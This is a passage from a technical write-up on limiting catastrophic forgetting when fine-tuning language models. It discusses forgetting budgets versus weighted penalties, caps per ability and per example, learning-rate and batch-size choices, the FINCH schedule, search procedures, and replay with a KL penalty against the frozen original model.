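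No weight w makes B the best of the four runs. Going from A to B adds 8 points of gain and 3 points of drop, so B beats A only if w is below 8/3. Going from B to C adds 12 points of gain and 2 points of drop, so B beats C only if w is above 6. The developer chooses C if the weight is between 1/7 and 4, A if it is above 4, and D if it is below 1/7. With a budget of 3 pp, however, the developer chooses B.

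On a plot of gain against drop, B lies below the straight line from A to C, which passes through a gain of 22 at a drop of 3. Das and Dennis (1997), in *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives*, explain geometrically why weighted sums can reach every part of the frontier only when it is convex. Here, convex means that each further point of drop adds no more gain than the one before. A frontier drawn from a few dozen noisy runs can easily have regions where this fails.

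A company could reach a point on the line by giving model A to 40% of its users and model C to the other 60%. The average gain would be 22 pp and the average drop 3 pp, which looks better than B, but most users would have a model with a drop of 5 pp. If the budget is meant to protect every user, only A or B meets it.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, work through a smooth example that shows how badly a weight can fail. Restated as gains and drops, it has a setting x between 0 and π/2, a drop of sin x and a gain of 1 − cos x. With a budget of 0.6, the best choice is the x at which sin x = 0.6, where the gain is 0.2. The weighted score is

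(1 − cos x) − w · sin x

For any w below 1, this score is highest at x = π/2, where both the gain and the drop are 1. For any w above 1, it is highest at x = 0, where both are zero. In theory, the correct weight for this budget is the Lagrange multiplier, which is 0.75. With that weight, the score is 0 at x = 0, 0.25 at x = π/2, and −0.25 at the setting the developer wants, which is the lowest score in the range.

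### Why the weight doesn't reveal the budget

The Lagrange multiplier is the rate at which the best possible gain grows as the budget grows. In the smooth example, raising the budget from 0.60 to 0.61 raises the best gain from 0.2000 to 0.2076, a rate of about 0.75 per unit of budget. A developer who knows this rate at the chosen budget can judge whether a slightly larger one would be worth it. But the rate depends on the whole frontier, so nobody knows it before running the experiments.

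This matters most when the weight is part of the training itself. Elastic weight consolidation and KL penalties both multiply the penalty by a weight λ. Mixing old and new examples also sets a weight, since Nair and colleagues show that training on pooled data minimises a sum of the tasks' losses, each weighted by the task's share of the examples. In all these cases the developer has to choose the weight and train the model before finding out how much it has lost. *CurvDelta* (Xiao, Liang and colleagues, 2026) notes that λ does not translate into the tolerance ε. If the penalty is on KL divergence and the budget is in percentage points of accuracy, the developer also has to convert between the two.

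Ramirez and colleagues give several reasons why a penalty's weight is hard to guess. The weight has no natural unit, its effect is often far from proportional, and a value that works for one model or task may fail for another. With several penalties, the developer has to choose all the weights together. In one of their experiments, they trained a network so that at least half of its parameters were zero. Landing within one percentage point of that target took seven full training runs, two to bracket the right penalty and five to close in on it. In another, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. Every penalty they tried either fell short of the target or overshot it and lost accuracy.

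A developer can still use a penalty under a budget. They treat the penalty's weight as a setting, like the learning rate, and use the budget rule to choose among the finished runs. Some algorithms instead adjust the weight during training until a stated cap is met.

Ramirez and colleagues also argue that a stated limit makes a developer easier to hold to account. Raising ε from 2 to 4 pp visibly relaxes the requirement, whereas halving λ has much the same effect but looks like ordinary tuning. They accept that penalties suit soft preferences, where no particular level of loss is unacceptable. They note that a model can satisfy a constraint on its training data and violate it on new data, so the budget applies to the drop on questions kept out of training.

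### What an average can hide

So far the budget has applied to the average loss over the retention suite, which can hide larger losses on individual benchmarks. Joshi and colleagues' SFT run on chemistry, for example, gained 34.6 pp on chemistry and lost 1.4 pp on average, which is within a budget of 2 pp.

| Ability | Before | After | Change (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 73.3% | 64.2% | −9.0 |
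| Resisting jailbreaks | 21.5% | 18.0% | −3.6 |
| Avoiding common falsehoods | 47.9% | 45.4% | −2.4 |
| Refusing harmful prompts | 77.2% | 75.1% | −2.1 |
| Mathematics | 72.3% | 70.2% | −2.1 |
| Common sense | 62.0% | 61.4% | −0.6 |
| General knowledge | 71.8% | 71.5% | −0.3 |
| Working out what a word refers to | 71.0% | 72.7% | +1.7 |
| Writing code | 60.1% | 65.9% | +5.8 |

The rise in coding offsets most of the fall in instruction following in the average. If the developer counted rises as zero, the average drop would be 2.2 pp and the run would fail. The result also depends on weighting all abilities equally. If half of users' requests depend mainly on following instructions and the other eight abilities share the rest equally, the average drop weighted by use is 4.7 pp.

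With nine abilities, an average budget of 2 pp would even allow one of them to fall by 18 pp while the other eight stayed the same. A cap on each ability rules this out:

dropₖ(r) ≤ εₖ for every ability k

The caps can differ, with perhaps 2 pp for refusing harmful prompts and 5 pp for common sense. The chemistry run would fail under any cap on instruction following below 9 pp. Giving important abilities more weight in the average protects them less reliably. Miettinen and Hakanen mention an example in which someone chooses a spouse from three candidates by weighting five criteria, and the result is the candidate who is worst on the most heavily weighted criterion.

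### Caps on individual examples

Losses can hide within a single ability too. A safety score may barely move while the model becomes much worse on a small group of prompts. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, therefore cap the share of examples that get much worse. They take a set of n safety prompts, each with a good answer, measure how much the loss on each answer has risen since before training (Δᵢ), and require

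(number of examples with Δᵢ > τ) / n ≤ α

This is a chance constraint. In their main experiments τ is 0.1 nats and α is 5%.

A cap on the average rise in loss gives a much weaker guarantee. With a cap of 0.05, the loss can rise by 0.55 on 9% of the examples if it stays the same on the rest. The guarantee is even weaker when some examples improve. A rise of 0.5 on 30% of the examples and a fall of 0.2 on the others average out to a rise of only 0.01.

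Entesari and Fazlyab tested their method, which enforces the cap during training, on 1,000 examples, half of them harmful requests with harmful answers. Much like the budget rule, their comparison looked for the method that learned most among those that kept harm near its starting level. On one task, school mathematics, their Qwen-3.5-4B model initially gave harmful responses to 35% of a set of harmful prompts and solved 17% of the problems. Ordinary SFT raised both figures to about 63%. Their method kept harmful responses at 36% and solved 27% of the problems, though the 27% varied by 11 points between seeds. Two other defences, AsFT and SafeLoRA, also kept harmful responses near 35% but solved only 14%, fewer than before training. AsFT had the lowest harm score of all, so a ranking by harm alone would have put it first. The cap applies to the loss on a fixed set of answers, which is only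 a substitute for measuring what the model writes itself.

A stricter version sets a limit for each example. In *Every Sample Counts*, for instance, Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026) required a model's probability of refusing to stay above one threshold for each unsafe prompt and below another for each harmless one. These limits are absolute, but a developer who wants to preserve old behaviour could set each one relative to the original model's score on that example.

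Hounie and colleagues compared per-example caps with an average cap and a fixed penalty on three tasks, focusing on the 5% of test examples with the worst violations. When they trained a model to rank text passages, the average violation in that group was 120 under the average cap, 105 under the penalty and 2.4 under per-example caps. For tool calling, the figures were 18, 16 and 9.4. On the ranking task, tightening the average cap or raising the penalty left the largest violations about as bad as before. Per-example caps also did best on the main objective in two of the three tasks. In tool calling, the average cap was ahead by less than the variation between runs.

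An average cap gives every example the same weight, so training can keep improving easy examples to make up for a few hard ones. Per-example caps give each example its own weight, which rises for as long as that example exceeds its cap.

Capping every example could let one mislabelled or impossible example block all learning. To avoid this, Hounie and colleagues let individual caps loosen, with a penalty that grows with the square of the loosening. In their safety experiment, 96% of responses were harmless under the strict caps, 77% with some loosening and 60% with more. Loosening the caps also kept the model closer to the helpful model it was meant to imitate. They object to chance constraints because the permitted 5% of examples may get worse by any amount.

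A developer choosing among finished runs can apply such a cap without a special training method. They only need to compare the answers to each question before and after training, and limit the share of previously correct answers that are now wrong. If the model draws its answers at random, some will change even without training. Running the original model twice shows how many, and the cap has to be larger than that.

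### How large the budget should be

Users notice failures, so it helps to express a drop in the success rate as a rise in failures. A fall from 99% to 98% doubles the number of failures, while a fall from 60% to 59% raises it by only 2.5%. In the chemistry run, failures to follow an instruction rose by a third, from 26.7 to 35.8 in every hundred. A company that handles 10,000 such instructions a day would have about 900 more failures a day if its users' requests resembled the test. Even a 1 pp drop may be too much for an ability that rarely fails, or one where a failure is dangerous.

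The value of the new skill sets an upper limit. Suppose that a share s of all requests needs the new skill and the rest need the old abilities. The overall success rate then changes by

s · gain − (1 − s) · drop

Users as a group benefit only if the drop is smaller than gain · s / (1 − s), where s is the share of requests that need the new skill. For a gain of 24 pp, the limit is 1.3 pp if 5% of requests need the new skill and 6 pp if 20% do. The formula also gives the exchange rate w = (1 − s)/s, the number of points of gain needed to offset each point of drop, which is 19 in the first case and 4 in the second. Maximising gain minus drop (w = 1) is right only when half of all requests need the new skill. At the limit, the developer has paid for training and users as a group are no better off, so a sensible budget is well below it. The formula treats all failures as equally bad, but a failure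 on something that used to work may annoy people more.

Measurement noise sets a lower limit on the budget. If a share f of the answers to n test questions switches between right and wrong after training, the standard error of the measured drop is about √(f/n). With 300 questions and 10% of answers switching, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points. Averaging over Joshi and colleagues' nine validation sets reduces it to about 0.6 points, so a developer using those sets can't reliably tell an average drop of 0.5 points from no drop.

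Noise makes tight caps on single abilities harder to use. Suppose a model has no net loss in any of nine abilities, but 10% of its answers in each have switched between right and wrong, equally often in each direction. With 300 questions per ability, the chance that at least one ability appears to break its cap is about 72% if each cap is 2 pp and about 2% if each is 5 pp. A developer who wants tight caps therefore needs larger tests for those abilities.

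The drop in other abilities also varies between seeds. For the SFT runs that Joshi and colleagues chose, the average drop had a standard deviation between seeds of 0.3 pp for chemistry, 0.4 pp for tool use and 1.7 pp for the bar exam. These are rough estimates from only three seeds each. A developer usually ships one model from one seed, so a run that meets the budget on average may still produce a model that exceeds it. The tool-use run's average drop of 2.8 pp meets a budget of 3 pp, but if the drops follow a normal distribution, about one seed in four would exceed it. The developer can allow for this by scoring the exact model that will be used and accepting it only if its measured drop is at least one standard error below ε.

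### Reporting the gain at several budgets

Any single budget can exclude a run that nearly meets it. Miettinen and Hakanen warn that the ε-constraint method will never find a promising solution that lies just beyond the bound. In the invented table, a budget of 4.5 pp would make the rule select run B, which gains 18 pp, and reject run C, which gains 30 pp but exceeds the budget by 0.5 pp, less than the standard error of a typical average drop.

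Developers can avoid such accidents by reporting the largest gain at each of several budgets. For the four invented runs, the gain is 10 pp at a budget of zero, 18 at 3 pp, 30 at 5 pp and 31 at 12 pp. Readers can then see that raising the budget from 3 to 5 pp adds 12 pp of gain, while raising it from 5 to 12 pp adds only 1. They can also apply their own limit.

In Joshi and colleagues' results with SFT, how much a larger budget helps depends on the skill. Raising the budget from 2 to 3 pp increased the gain on chemistry from 34.6 to 35.6 pp, which is less than the variation between seeds. The gain rose from 25.1 to 28.5 pp on tool use and stayed at 7.3 pp on the bar exam. Comparisons between training methods can also change with the budget, so results at a single budget may favor one method.

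The developer should still choose the budget for the finished product before seeing these figures. Otherwise it is easy to pick whichever budget favours the most impressive-looking run. If the figures show a much better run just over budget, the developer can raise the budget openly, recording the old value, the new value and the reason, and then score that run on test questions not used in the decision.

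## Finding the best run within the budget

A developer can apply the budget rule only to runs that have already been trained, so they need a way to produce good ones without training hundreds of models. The learning rate, batch size, number of epochs and optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) have the most effect on how much of the new skill a model learns and how much of its other abilities it loses.

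### Learning rate

Learning rates for fine-tuning are mostly between 0.000005 and 0.0001. They are given here in units of 10⁻⁵, so a rate of 3 means 0.00003. Joshi and colleagues trained three models at high rates, roughly reproducing earlier papers that had reported severe forgetting, and then repeated the training at lower rates with smaller batches. Gains and drops are in percentage points.

| New skill | Model | Lower rate (batch) | Gain | Drop | Higher rate (batch) | Gain | Drop |
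|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | Qwen2.5-7B | 1 (16) | 25.1 | 1.4 | 5 (64) | 26.1 | 10.7 |
| MMLU | Llama-3.1-8B | 1 (16) | 12.1 | −0.6 | 5 (128) | 9.3 | 33.0 |
| IFEval | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5 (32) | 18.2 | 1.6 | 5 (128) | 22.6 | 25.9 |
| MMLU | Llama-3.2-1B | 2 (16) | 6.2 | 2.7 | 10 (128) | 4.3 | 24.0 |
| IFEval | Llama-3.2-1B | 2 (16) | 24.6 | 3.9 | 10 (128) | 26.3 | 20.8 |

Under a budget of 2 percentage points, every higher-rate run fails and the first three lower-rate runs pass. On MMLU, the lower rate also gained more. The lower rate fell furthest behind in gain on IFEval with the 8B model, where it gained 4.4 points less than the higher rate but its drop was 24 points smaller. In the tool-use pair, the higher rate cut the instruction-following score from 73.3% to 40.1%, while the lower rate left it at 69.9%.

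Each pair changes the rate and the batch size together. To study the rate more closely, Joshi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for two epochs at each of seven rates from 0.5 to 10, and took the best of three batch sizes at each rate. The gain rose with the rate up to a point, and the drop rose too. Several rates came within 3 pp of the best gain. For chemistry and tool use, the drop varied sharply among these rates, sometimes exceeding 12 pp.

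The best rate also depends on the skill. Joshi and colleagues maximised gain minus drop with a rate of 3 for chemistry, 2 for tool use and 5 for the bar exam. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) had already found in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities* that a smaller learning rate could preserve much more general ability at a comparable score in the new domain, though it doesn't always remove the loss.

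### Why a higher rate does more damage

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, fine-tuned four models of about one billion weights on conversations with an assistant and tracked their scores on six multiple-choice tests of general ability. At the same training loss, models trained with higher learning rates scored lower on these tests, so the lower scores were not simply a result of training the models further.

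They measured the angle between the internal states of the original and the fine-tuned model to see where the difference came from. The angle is zero for identical models and grows as the model's internal representation of text changes. Most of the gap between rates opened in the early steps. Within a single step, the angle grew roughly in proportion to the step's length, but the drop in loss grew more slowly.

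Suppose a short step lowers the loss by 0.10 and turns the representation by 0.01 radians, while a step twice as long lowers the loss by 0.15 and turns the representation by 0.02 radians. Lowering the loss by 0.30 takes three short steps or two long ones. If the turns add up, the short steps turn the representation by 0.03 radians in total and the long ones by 0.04.

The damage also depends on how sharply the loss curves around the starting weights. On the loss ½hθ², where h is the curvature, a gradient step with learning rate η multiplies θ by 1 − ηh, so each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last if η exceeds 2/h. During training, the curvature tends to rise to about 2/η and stay near it. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, which lets the curvature rise further. Rofin and colleagues found that later checkpoints of the same model were sharper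 and lost more of their abilities when fine-tuned at a fixed learning rate. In SmolLM3, a model with three billion weights, forgetting jumped at the point in pretraining where its developers began lowering the learning rate.

This would explain why Jacob Springer and colleagues found that more pretraining can leave a model worse after fine-tuning. The evidence is mostly correlational, though. When Rofin and colleagues continued SmolLM3's pretraining for 2,000 steps with and without a falling learning rate, sharpness didn't rise in either run. They suspect that the runs were too short or that their different training text interfered. Regardless, a learning rate that was safe for one model may not be safe for another, even a later version of the same one.

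The advice to use the smallest rate that doesn't hurt the new task suits a developer who needs a certain gain and wants to lose as little as possible. Under a forgetting budget, the developer instead wants the largest gain within a fixed limit on loss, and the best run usually has a rate close to the highest that the budget allows.

### Batch size, epochs and the cost of small steps

Lower learning rates need more steps. To a first approximation, one step lowers the new-task loss by the learning rate η times the squared length of the gradient, so a rate five times lower needs about five times as many steps for the same progress. A developer can take more steps by using smaller batches or training for more epochs.

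Smaller batches add steps with less compute, because the model processes the same number of examples however many steps they are split into. The main drawback is that training takes longer for a developer with many processors, because small batches are harder to split between them. In the tool-use pair above, the higher-rate run took about 126 steps at a rate of 5, and the lower-rate run took about 506 steps at a rate of 1. Multiplying steps by rate gives 630 and 506, so the two runs had similar total movement available. Their gains were nearly the same, but the higher-rate run lost over seven times as much.

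Joshi and colleagues found that, at learning rates too low to cause heavy forgetting, batches of 16 generally matched or beat larger ones on the new skill and caused no extra forgetting. At higher rates, the effect of batch size varied by task. Larger batches average out some of the noise in the gradient, which can make training at a high rate more stable, but rates that high seldom keep losses within a budget of 2 or 3 pp.

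Adding epochs helped less. A third epoch increases training compute by half. On chemistry, it slightly raised the gain at low learning rates and hardly changed retention, but the low-rate runs still fell short of what higher rates achieved in two epochs. Rofin and colleagues trained for up to 30,000 steps of 256 examples, so their low-rate models had far longer to catch up. However, they compared models by training loss and give no advice on how the score on new questions trades off against forgetting.

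Training for fewer epochs does not fix a learning rate that is too high, because the heavy losses of existing abilities in Joshi and colleagues' runs began early in training. Replay, which mixes old material into the batches, can make a higher rate tolerable, so it is another way to avoid the extra steps that a lower rate requires.

### Lowering the rate while the loss is high

If the early steps cause most of the forgetting, a developer could use a low learning rate for those steps and a higher one later. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (Prashant, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) derives such a schedule from a limit on how much one step can raise the loss on old tasks.

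The argument is easiest to follow for a single position. If the model gives the right token a probability of p, the loss there is ℓ = −ln p. The gradient of ℓ with respect to the model's token scores is p − 1 for the right token and, for each wrong token, that token's probability. The wrong tokens' probabilities add up to 1 − p, so the squared length of this gradient is at most 2(1 − p)². Because 1 − p is never more than 1 and never more than −ln p,

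2(1 − p)² ≤ 2(1 − p) ≤ 2ℓ

The length is therefore at most √(2ℓ). If the weights and the values inside the network stay bounded, backpropagating the gradient to the weights multiplies its length by at most a constant M. For a batch with average loss L, the gradient g then has length at most M√(2L).

A step moves the weights by ηg. If the gradient of the loss on any old example is no longer than G, and its curvature is no greater than K, one step raises the old loss by at most

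ηG‖g‖ + ½η²K‖g‖² ≤ C₁ · η√L + C₂ · η²L

where C₁ = √2 · GM and C₂ = KM². With a small η, the first term dominates. A fixed rate therefore allows the most forgetting per step when the new-task loss is high, which is usually at the start. Keeping η√L constant evens out the limit, and Prashant and colleagues built their schedule, which they call FINCH, on that idea:

η = min(η_base / √L̄, η_max)

L̄ is a running average of recent batch losses, and η_max is 5. With η_base at 1, the rate is 0.5 when L̄ is 4, 1 when L̄ is 1, and 2 when L̄ is 0.25. The rate rises as the loss falls, which is nearly the reverse of the usual schedule, where the rate rises quickly and then declines.

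The bound can't predict a retention drop because it limits only the worst case and nobody knows its constants for a real model. It also assumes plain gradient descent, but the experiments used AdamW, a variant of Adam. AdamW's rescaling also keeps a large gradient from producing a proportionally large step. The case for FINCH therefore depends on its experimental results.

Prashant and colleagues tested FINCH on Qwen3-4B and Llama-3-8B with three new skills: answering chemistry questions, recalling facts about 200 invented authors, and following instructions in Galician. They measured retention on HellaSwag, WinoGrande, MMLU and IFEval. The average drop on these benchmarks, summed over the six combinations of model and skill, was 61.9 points with ordinary SFT and 3.9 with FINCH, a reduction of 93%. Scores on the new skills were similar.

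That comparison favors FINCH, because the SFT runs were chosen by their score on the new skill alone. SFT was also tested with the highest fixed rate that kept the validation drop below 2 pp, which is close to the budget rule. By the same sum, those runs lost only 4.9 points. FINCH's advantage over a well-chosen low rate was mainly in gain, as these Qwen3-4B results show (in percentage points).

| Method | New facts: gain | New facts: drop | Chemistry: gain | Chemistry: drop |
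|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, best new-task score | 30.0 | 9.6 | 33.3 | 10.9 |
| SFT, low fixed rate | 12.3 | 1.5 | 27.5 | −0.6 |
| Token reweighting (TALR) | 9.0 | 2.5 | 19.1 | −0.1 |
| FINCH | 29.8 | −0.1 | 35.8 | 1.6 |

FINCH scored higher on the new skill than the low fixed rate in all six combinations, but it would not always be the best choice under a budget. For Galician on Qwen3-4B, it lost 2.4 pp, which would exceed a budget of 2 pp, while the low fixed rate lost 0.7 pp. The four-test average also does not measure calibration, the match between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy. After the model learned the invented facts, its calibration error rose by 9.1 points with FINCH and 14.7 with SFT.

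The table's third method, token-adaptive loss reweighting (TALR), comes from Lin and colleagues. It reduces the influence of tokens that the model finds hard, since those produce the largest gradients. In the version that *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, a token with loss ℓ gets the weight

w = max(e^(−ℓ/τ), 0.01)

where τ is the median of the average losses of the sequences in the batch. With τ = 0.5, a token to which the model gave a probability of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.81, one at 0.5 gets 0.25, and one at 0.05 gets the minimum of 0.01.

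Lin and colleagues found that TALR balanced new and old abilities better than several alternatives, including LoRA and a penalty on weight changes, but Prashant and colleagues found that it held back the new skill. The two studies used different tasks, which probably matters. If the new skill consists of names and facts the model has never seen, the hard tokens are what it has to learn. A low fixed rate also held back new facts more, reducing the gain by 18 pp on the invented facts but only 6 pp on chemistry. A developer teaching a model new facts therefore has more reason to try FINCH than one teaching it to apply what it mostly knows.

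### The optimizer

Most developers fine-tune with AdamW, and most open models were pretrained with it too. Some recent ones were pretrained with Muon instead, an optimizer that treats each weight matrix as a whole and spreads its update over many directions. In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) pretrained GPT-2-small, a small, early language model, once with each optimizer. They then fine-tuned both versions with both optimizers on mathematics, general instructions and code, using many learning rates. In every case, the optimizer used in pretraining gave the better trade-off frontier, with less forgetting at the same new-task loss.

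They explain this through the inputs that each layer of the network receives. If fine-tuning changes a layer's weights by ΔW, and x is an input the layer receives on old text, the damage is roughly

½ · average of ‖ΔW x‖²

Adam-like optimizers limit how much each weight changes. If no weight changes by more than r, no output of the layer changes by more than r times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of its input x. Among inputs of the same Euclidean length, this sum is smaller for sparse ones, which have few entries far from zero. For example, an input with one entry of 1 and the rest zero has the same length as an input with four entries of 0.5, but the sums are 1 and 2. Liu and colleagues found that pretraining with AdamW produces sparser inputs than pretraining with Muon, so an Adam-like update disturbs an AdamW model less. The full proof needs several simplifying assumptions.

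At a larger scale, they tested only an AdamW-pretrained model, Llama-2-7B, because they had no Muon-pretrained model of suitable size. Fine-tuning it on mathematics with AdamW gave a better frontier than Muon or LoRA. For most developers, this supports the usual choice of AdamW. Anyone starting from a Muon-pretrained model should include Muon among the runs, although it may not be ideal for every skill. GPT-2 trained with Muon throughout had a lower loss after pretraining than GPT-2 trained with AdamW throughout, but a slightly worse frontier for mathematics.

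Their method of drawing frontiers is also useful in a search. They scored checkpoints saved partway through each run as well as the final model. Each checkpoint is another candidate to check against the budget, and the only extra work is scoring it.

### A search with four settings

Seven rates and three batch sizes make 21 settings. With three seeds for each, that means 63 trainings for every new skill, along with a full set of retention tests for each. Joshi and colleagues propose a shorter search:

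1. List the learning rates in order. Theirs are 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10.
2. Use the smallest batch size, 16, and train at the middle rate, 3. Measure the drop on the validation questions.
3. If the drop is over the limit, go to the middle of the lower rates; otherwise go to the middle of the higher ones. Halve the remaining list in this way until it is empty. Seven rates take three trainings per seed.
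4. Take the best setting so far and try its rate with the next larger batch size. If the result is better, repeat the rate search at that batch size. If not, stop.

They set the limit at 2 pp and defined the best setting as the one where gain minus drop is largest. The limit only guides their search, so their final setting may exceed it. A developer with a budget would set the limit to ε and choose the setting with the largest gain among those that meet it. The developer would need to add lower rates to the list if even the lowest rate exceeds the budget, and higher rates if the highest rate meets it.

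Joshi and colleagues tested the procedure on results they already had from the full set of 21. For each skill, the procedure looked at four settings, three for the rate and one for the batch size, and the larger batch never helped. For chemistry and tool use, it found the same setting as the full search. The path for tool use must have been 3, then 1, then 2, since no other path through the list ends at the rate the full search chose.

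On the bar exam, the procedure chose a setting whose gain minus drop was 2.72 pp below the best. The best setting had a rate of 5 and a drop of 9.9 pp. The first run, at a rate of 3, must have lost more than 2 pp, because otherwise the next run would have been at 5. The search therefore moved to lower rates and never tried the best setting. For a developer with a budget of 2 or 3 pp, missing that setting is not an error, because its drop is far over budget. Joshi and colleagues don't report how often the procedure finds the largest gain within a budget.

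The halving works only if the drop rises steadily with the rate, and noise can hide that rise. A mistake at the first step permanently rules out half of the list. When a measured drop is within about one standard error of the limit, another seed is worth training before moving on. A developer who distrusts the halving can use the smaller fixed grid that Joshi and colleagues suggest, with rates of 1, 2, 5 and 10 and batches of 16 and 32, which takes eight settings instead of four.

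### Three protected abilities instead of nine

Scoring can also take less compute. Scores on most of the nine old abilities rose and fell together across the chemistry runs, which suggests that a few abilities could stand for the rest. Joshi and colleagues tried each of the 84 possible sets of three abilities in place of the full suite, both for SFT and for self-distillation, an on-policy method. Only 23 sets led to the same chemistry settings as the full suite for both methods.

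From these they picked MMLU, MATH and WildGuardTest, which cover general knowledge, mathematics and refusing harmful prompts. This trio then led to the same choices as the full suite for tool use and the bar exam, using 1,303 validation questions per model instead of 3,273. Of the 23 trios, 12 matched all of the full suite's choices. The others led to at least one different choice, but none lowered gain minus drop by more than 1.4 pp.

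A developer working within a budget needs to know the size of each run's drop as well as how the runs rank, and a trio of abilities is less exact about size. On the test questions, the three abilities fell by an average of 1.5 pp in the chosen chemistry run, 2.2 pp in the tool-use run and 10.5 pp in the bar-exam run. The averages over all nine abilities were 1.4, 2.8 and 9.9 pp. With a budget of 2.5 pp, the tool-use run would have passed if judged by the trio but failed if judged by all nine. The trio also leaves out instruction following, which fell by 9 pp in the chemistry run. A developer can therefore use three abilities to guide the search, but needs to test the finalists on the full suite. For the first skill, the developer needs to use the full suite throughout, because those results show which trio to trust.

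### Warning signs that failed

Spotting a bad run from its training statistics would take even less compute, since it requires no tests of old abilities. Joshi and colleagues used three measures of distance to track how far the weights had moved, both in absolute terms and relative to their starting size. They also tracked the loss on the new task. Neither the distances nor the loss noticeably separated the runs with catastrophic forgetting from the others.

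The distance the weights move is a poor guide on its own because the harm also depends on how sharply the loss on old tasks curves in that direction. Training loss can also miss differences in forgetting, since the models of Rofin and colleagues reached the same loss with different amounts of it.

Capping the gradient's length did little to reduce the loss of existing abilities. When Prashant and colleagues lowered the cap from 1 to 0.01 while Qwen3-4B learned the invented facts, the drop shrank only from 9.6 to 8.3 pp. A cap of 0.001 still left a drop of 7.1 pp and reduced the new skill by 12 pp. Adam may be part of the reason, because its rescaling largely restores the size of a step after the cap has shrunk the gradient.

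Two other measures look more promising. Rofin and colleagues found that, at a given training loss, the angle between old and new internal states was larger at higher learning rates, and Shenfeld and colleagues found that KL divergence on the new task tracks forgetting. Until someone shows that such a measure can reliably identify bad runs, a developer has to test old abilities directly. Heavy forgetting starts early, so testing three old abilities partway through a run can show that the learning rate is far too high before training ends.

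## Rehearsing old material while the new skill is learned

A low learning rate limits the damage from each step, but the gradient still contains nothing about the old skills. Replay changes that. The model trains on some old material alongside the new examples, and each step lowers a combined loss:

L_total = L_new + λ · L_replay

L_new is the loss on the new task, L_replay is the loss on the old material, and λ is the weight on L_replay. Training with λ = 0 is ordinary fine-tuning. A larger λ better preserves the model's behaviour on the old material, but the model learns less of the new skill.

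Mixing old examples into the batches has the same effect. If a share p of the examples is old, the average loss is (1 − p) · L_new + p · L_replay, which has its minimum at the same weights as the formula above with λ = p/(1 − p). A mixture with 1% old material corresponds to a λ of about 0.01, and an even mixture to a λ of 1.

Replay is easiest when the developer knows which ability to protect and has training data for it. In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Mathematical Reasoning Finetuning through Mixed Training*, Reynolds (2025) trained Flan-T5-Base, a 250-million-weight model, on simple equations. The old ability to protect was judging whether one sentence follows from another. Training on equations alone raised the maths score from 3.1% to 12.0% but cut the old score from 81.0% to 16.5%. When one example in sixteen came from the old task, the maths score reached 11.7% and the old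 score rose to 83.8%.

Reynolds ran each experiment once, at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, far above the usual range, so ordinary training may look worse than it had to. The old examples also came from the same dataset as the test. A general assistant has too many abilities for anyone to collect examples of each, so it needs a broader source of old material.

### Letting the old model write the replay text

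The old model can supply that material itself. It learned to imitate its pretraining text, so text that it writes freely resembles what it learned from. Marek and colleagues use this as follows:

1. Freeze a copy of the model before fine-tuning.
2. Give the copy only the marker that opens a document and let it write, drawing each token from its own probabilities, up to a fixed length.
3. During fine-tuning, run both the frozen copy and the model in training on this text, and compute KL(old ‖ new) at every position.
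4. Multiply the average by λ and add it to the loss on the new task.

By default, the replay batch is a quarter the size of the new-task batch, so the model in training processes about a quarter more text per step. Computing the frozen copy's predictions adds some further compute.

An initial test of the idea used a tiny model with two million weights, which learned to add, reverse, sort and add modulo 1,000 in turn. Before each new task, a frozen copy of the current model generated problems for replay. Replay completely preserved the model's accuracy on earlier tasks, which ordinary training destroyed.

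In a more realistic experiment, Marek and colleagues pretrained a model with 205 million weights on 30 billion tokens of general web text, then fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematical text with λ = 10. Ordinary fine-tuning learned the mathematics well but raised the loss on general text. The KL penalty led to the least forgetting, and self-generated text worked about as well as real pretraining text. Every method used a learning rate of 1, so replay prevented forgetting that a low rate alone had not.

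### Why KL works better than next-token loss

L_replay could also be the plain next-token loss on the replay text. On text that the old model wrote, the two losses have the same gradient on average, but they differ a great deal on any single token.

In the earlier example, the old model gives "yes", "no" and "maybe" probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the new model hasn't changed yet, the gradient of the KL penalty with respect to its token scores is zero, because that gradient is the new probabilities minus the old ones. The next-token loss compares the new probabilities with the one token that the old model sampled. Its gradient is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1) if that token was "yes", (0.7, −0.8, 0.1) if it was "no" and (0.7, 0.2, −0.9) if it was "maybe". These average to zero when weighted by how often each token occurs, but the gradient from any single token still changes the weights even though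 the model has forgotten nothing. In the maths experiment, the next-token loss did slightly worse than the KL penalty.

On text from another source, the next-token gradients don't cancel. If the three words make up 50%, 30% and 20% of that text, the average gradient is (0.2, −0.1, −0.1), and training makes "yes" less likely. The KL gradient is still zero because the reference is still the frozen model.

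Marek and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on about 200,000 examples of Verilog. Llama's pretraining data are not public, so they tried replaying either text that Llama wrote itself or pretraining text from another open model, OLMo 3. Penalizing the KL divergence from the original model's predictions nearly eliminated forgetting with either text. Training on the OLMo text with the next-token loss caused more forgetting than fine-tuning with no replay. They suggest that this forced Llama to learn a new kind of text on top of Verilog. On Llama's own text, where the two losses agree on average, they attribute the difference in results to the next-token loss's noisier gradients and a small batch size. They measured the new skill by how often the model correctly predicted the next token of unseen Verilog, which doesn't show whether the circuits it writes work.

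Free writing may not cover what an assistant learned after pretraining. Starting from the opening marker alone, Llama produced the title of a clinical trial, a passage on the history of Cinderella and some Python code. Text like that seldom shows an assistant refusing a request or keeping to a required format. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) had an easier starting point because it used Nemotron 3 Super, an open Nvidia model whose post-training data are public. It mixed some of those data with the unmodified model's own answers, including long reasoning. A developer without the original data can still collect varied prompts and record the old model's answers.

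### The penalty needs old prompts

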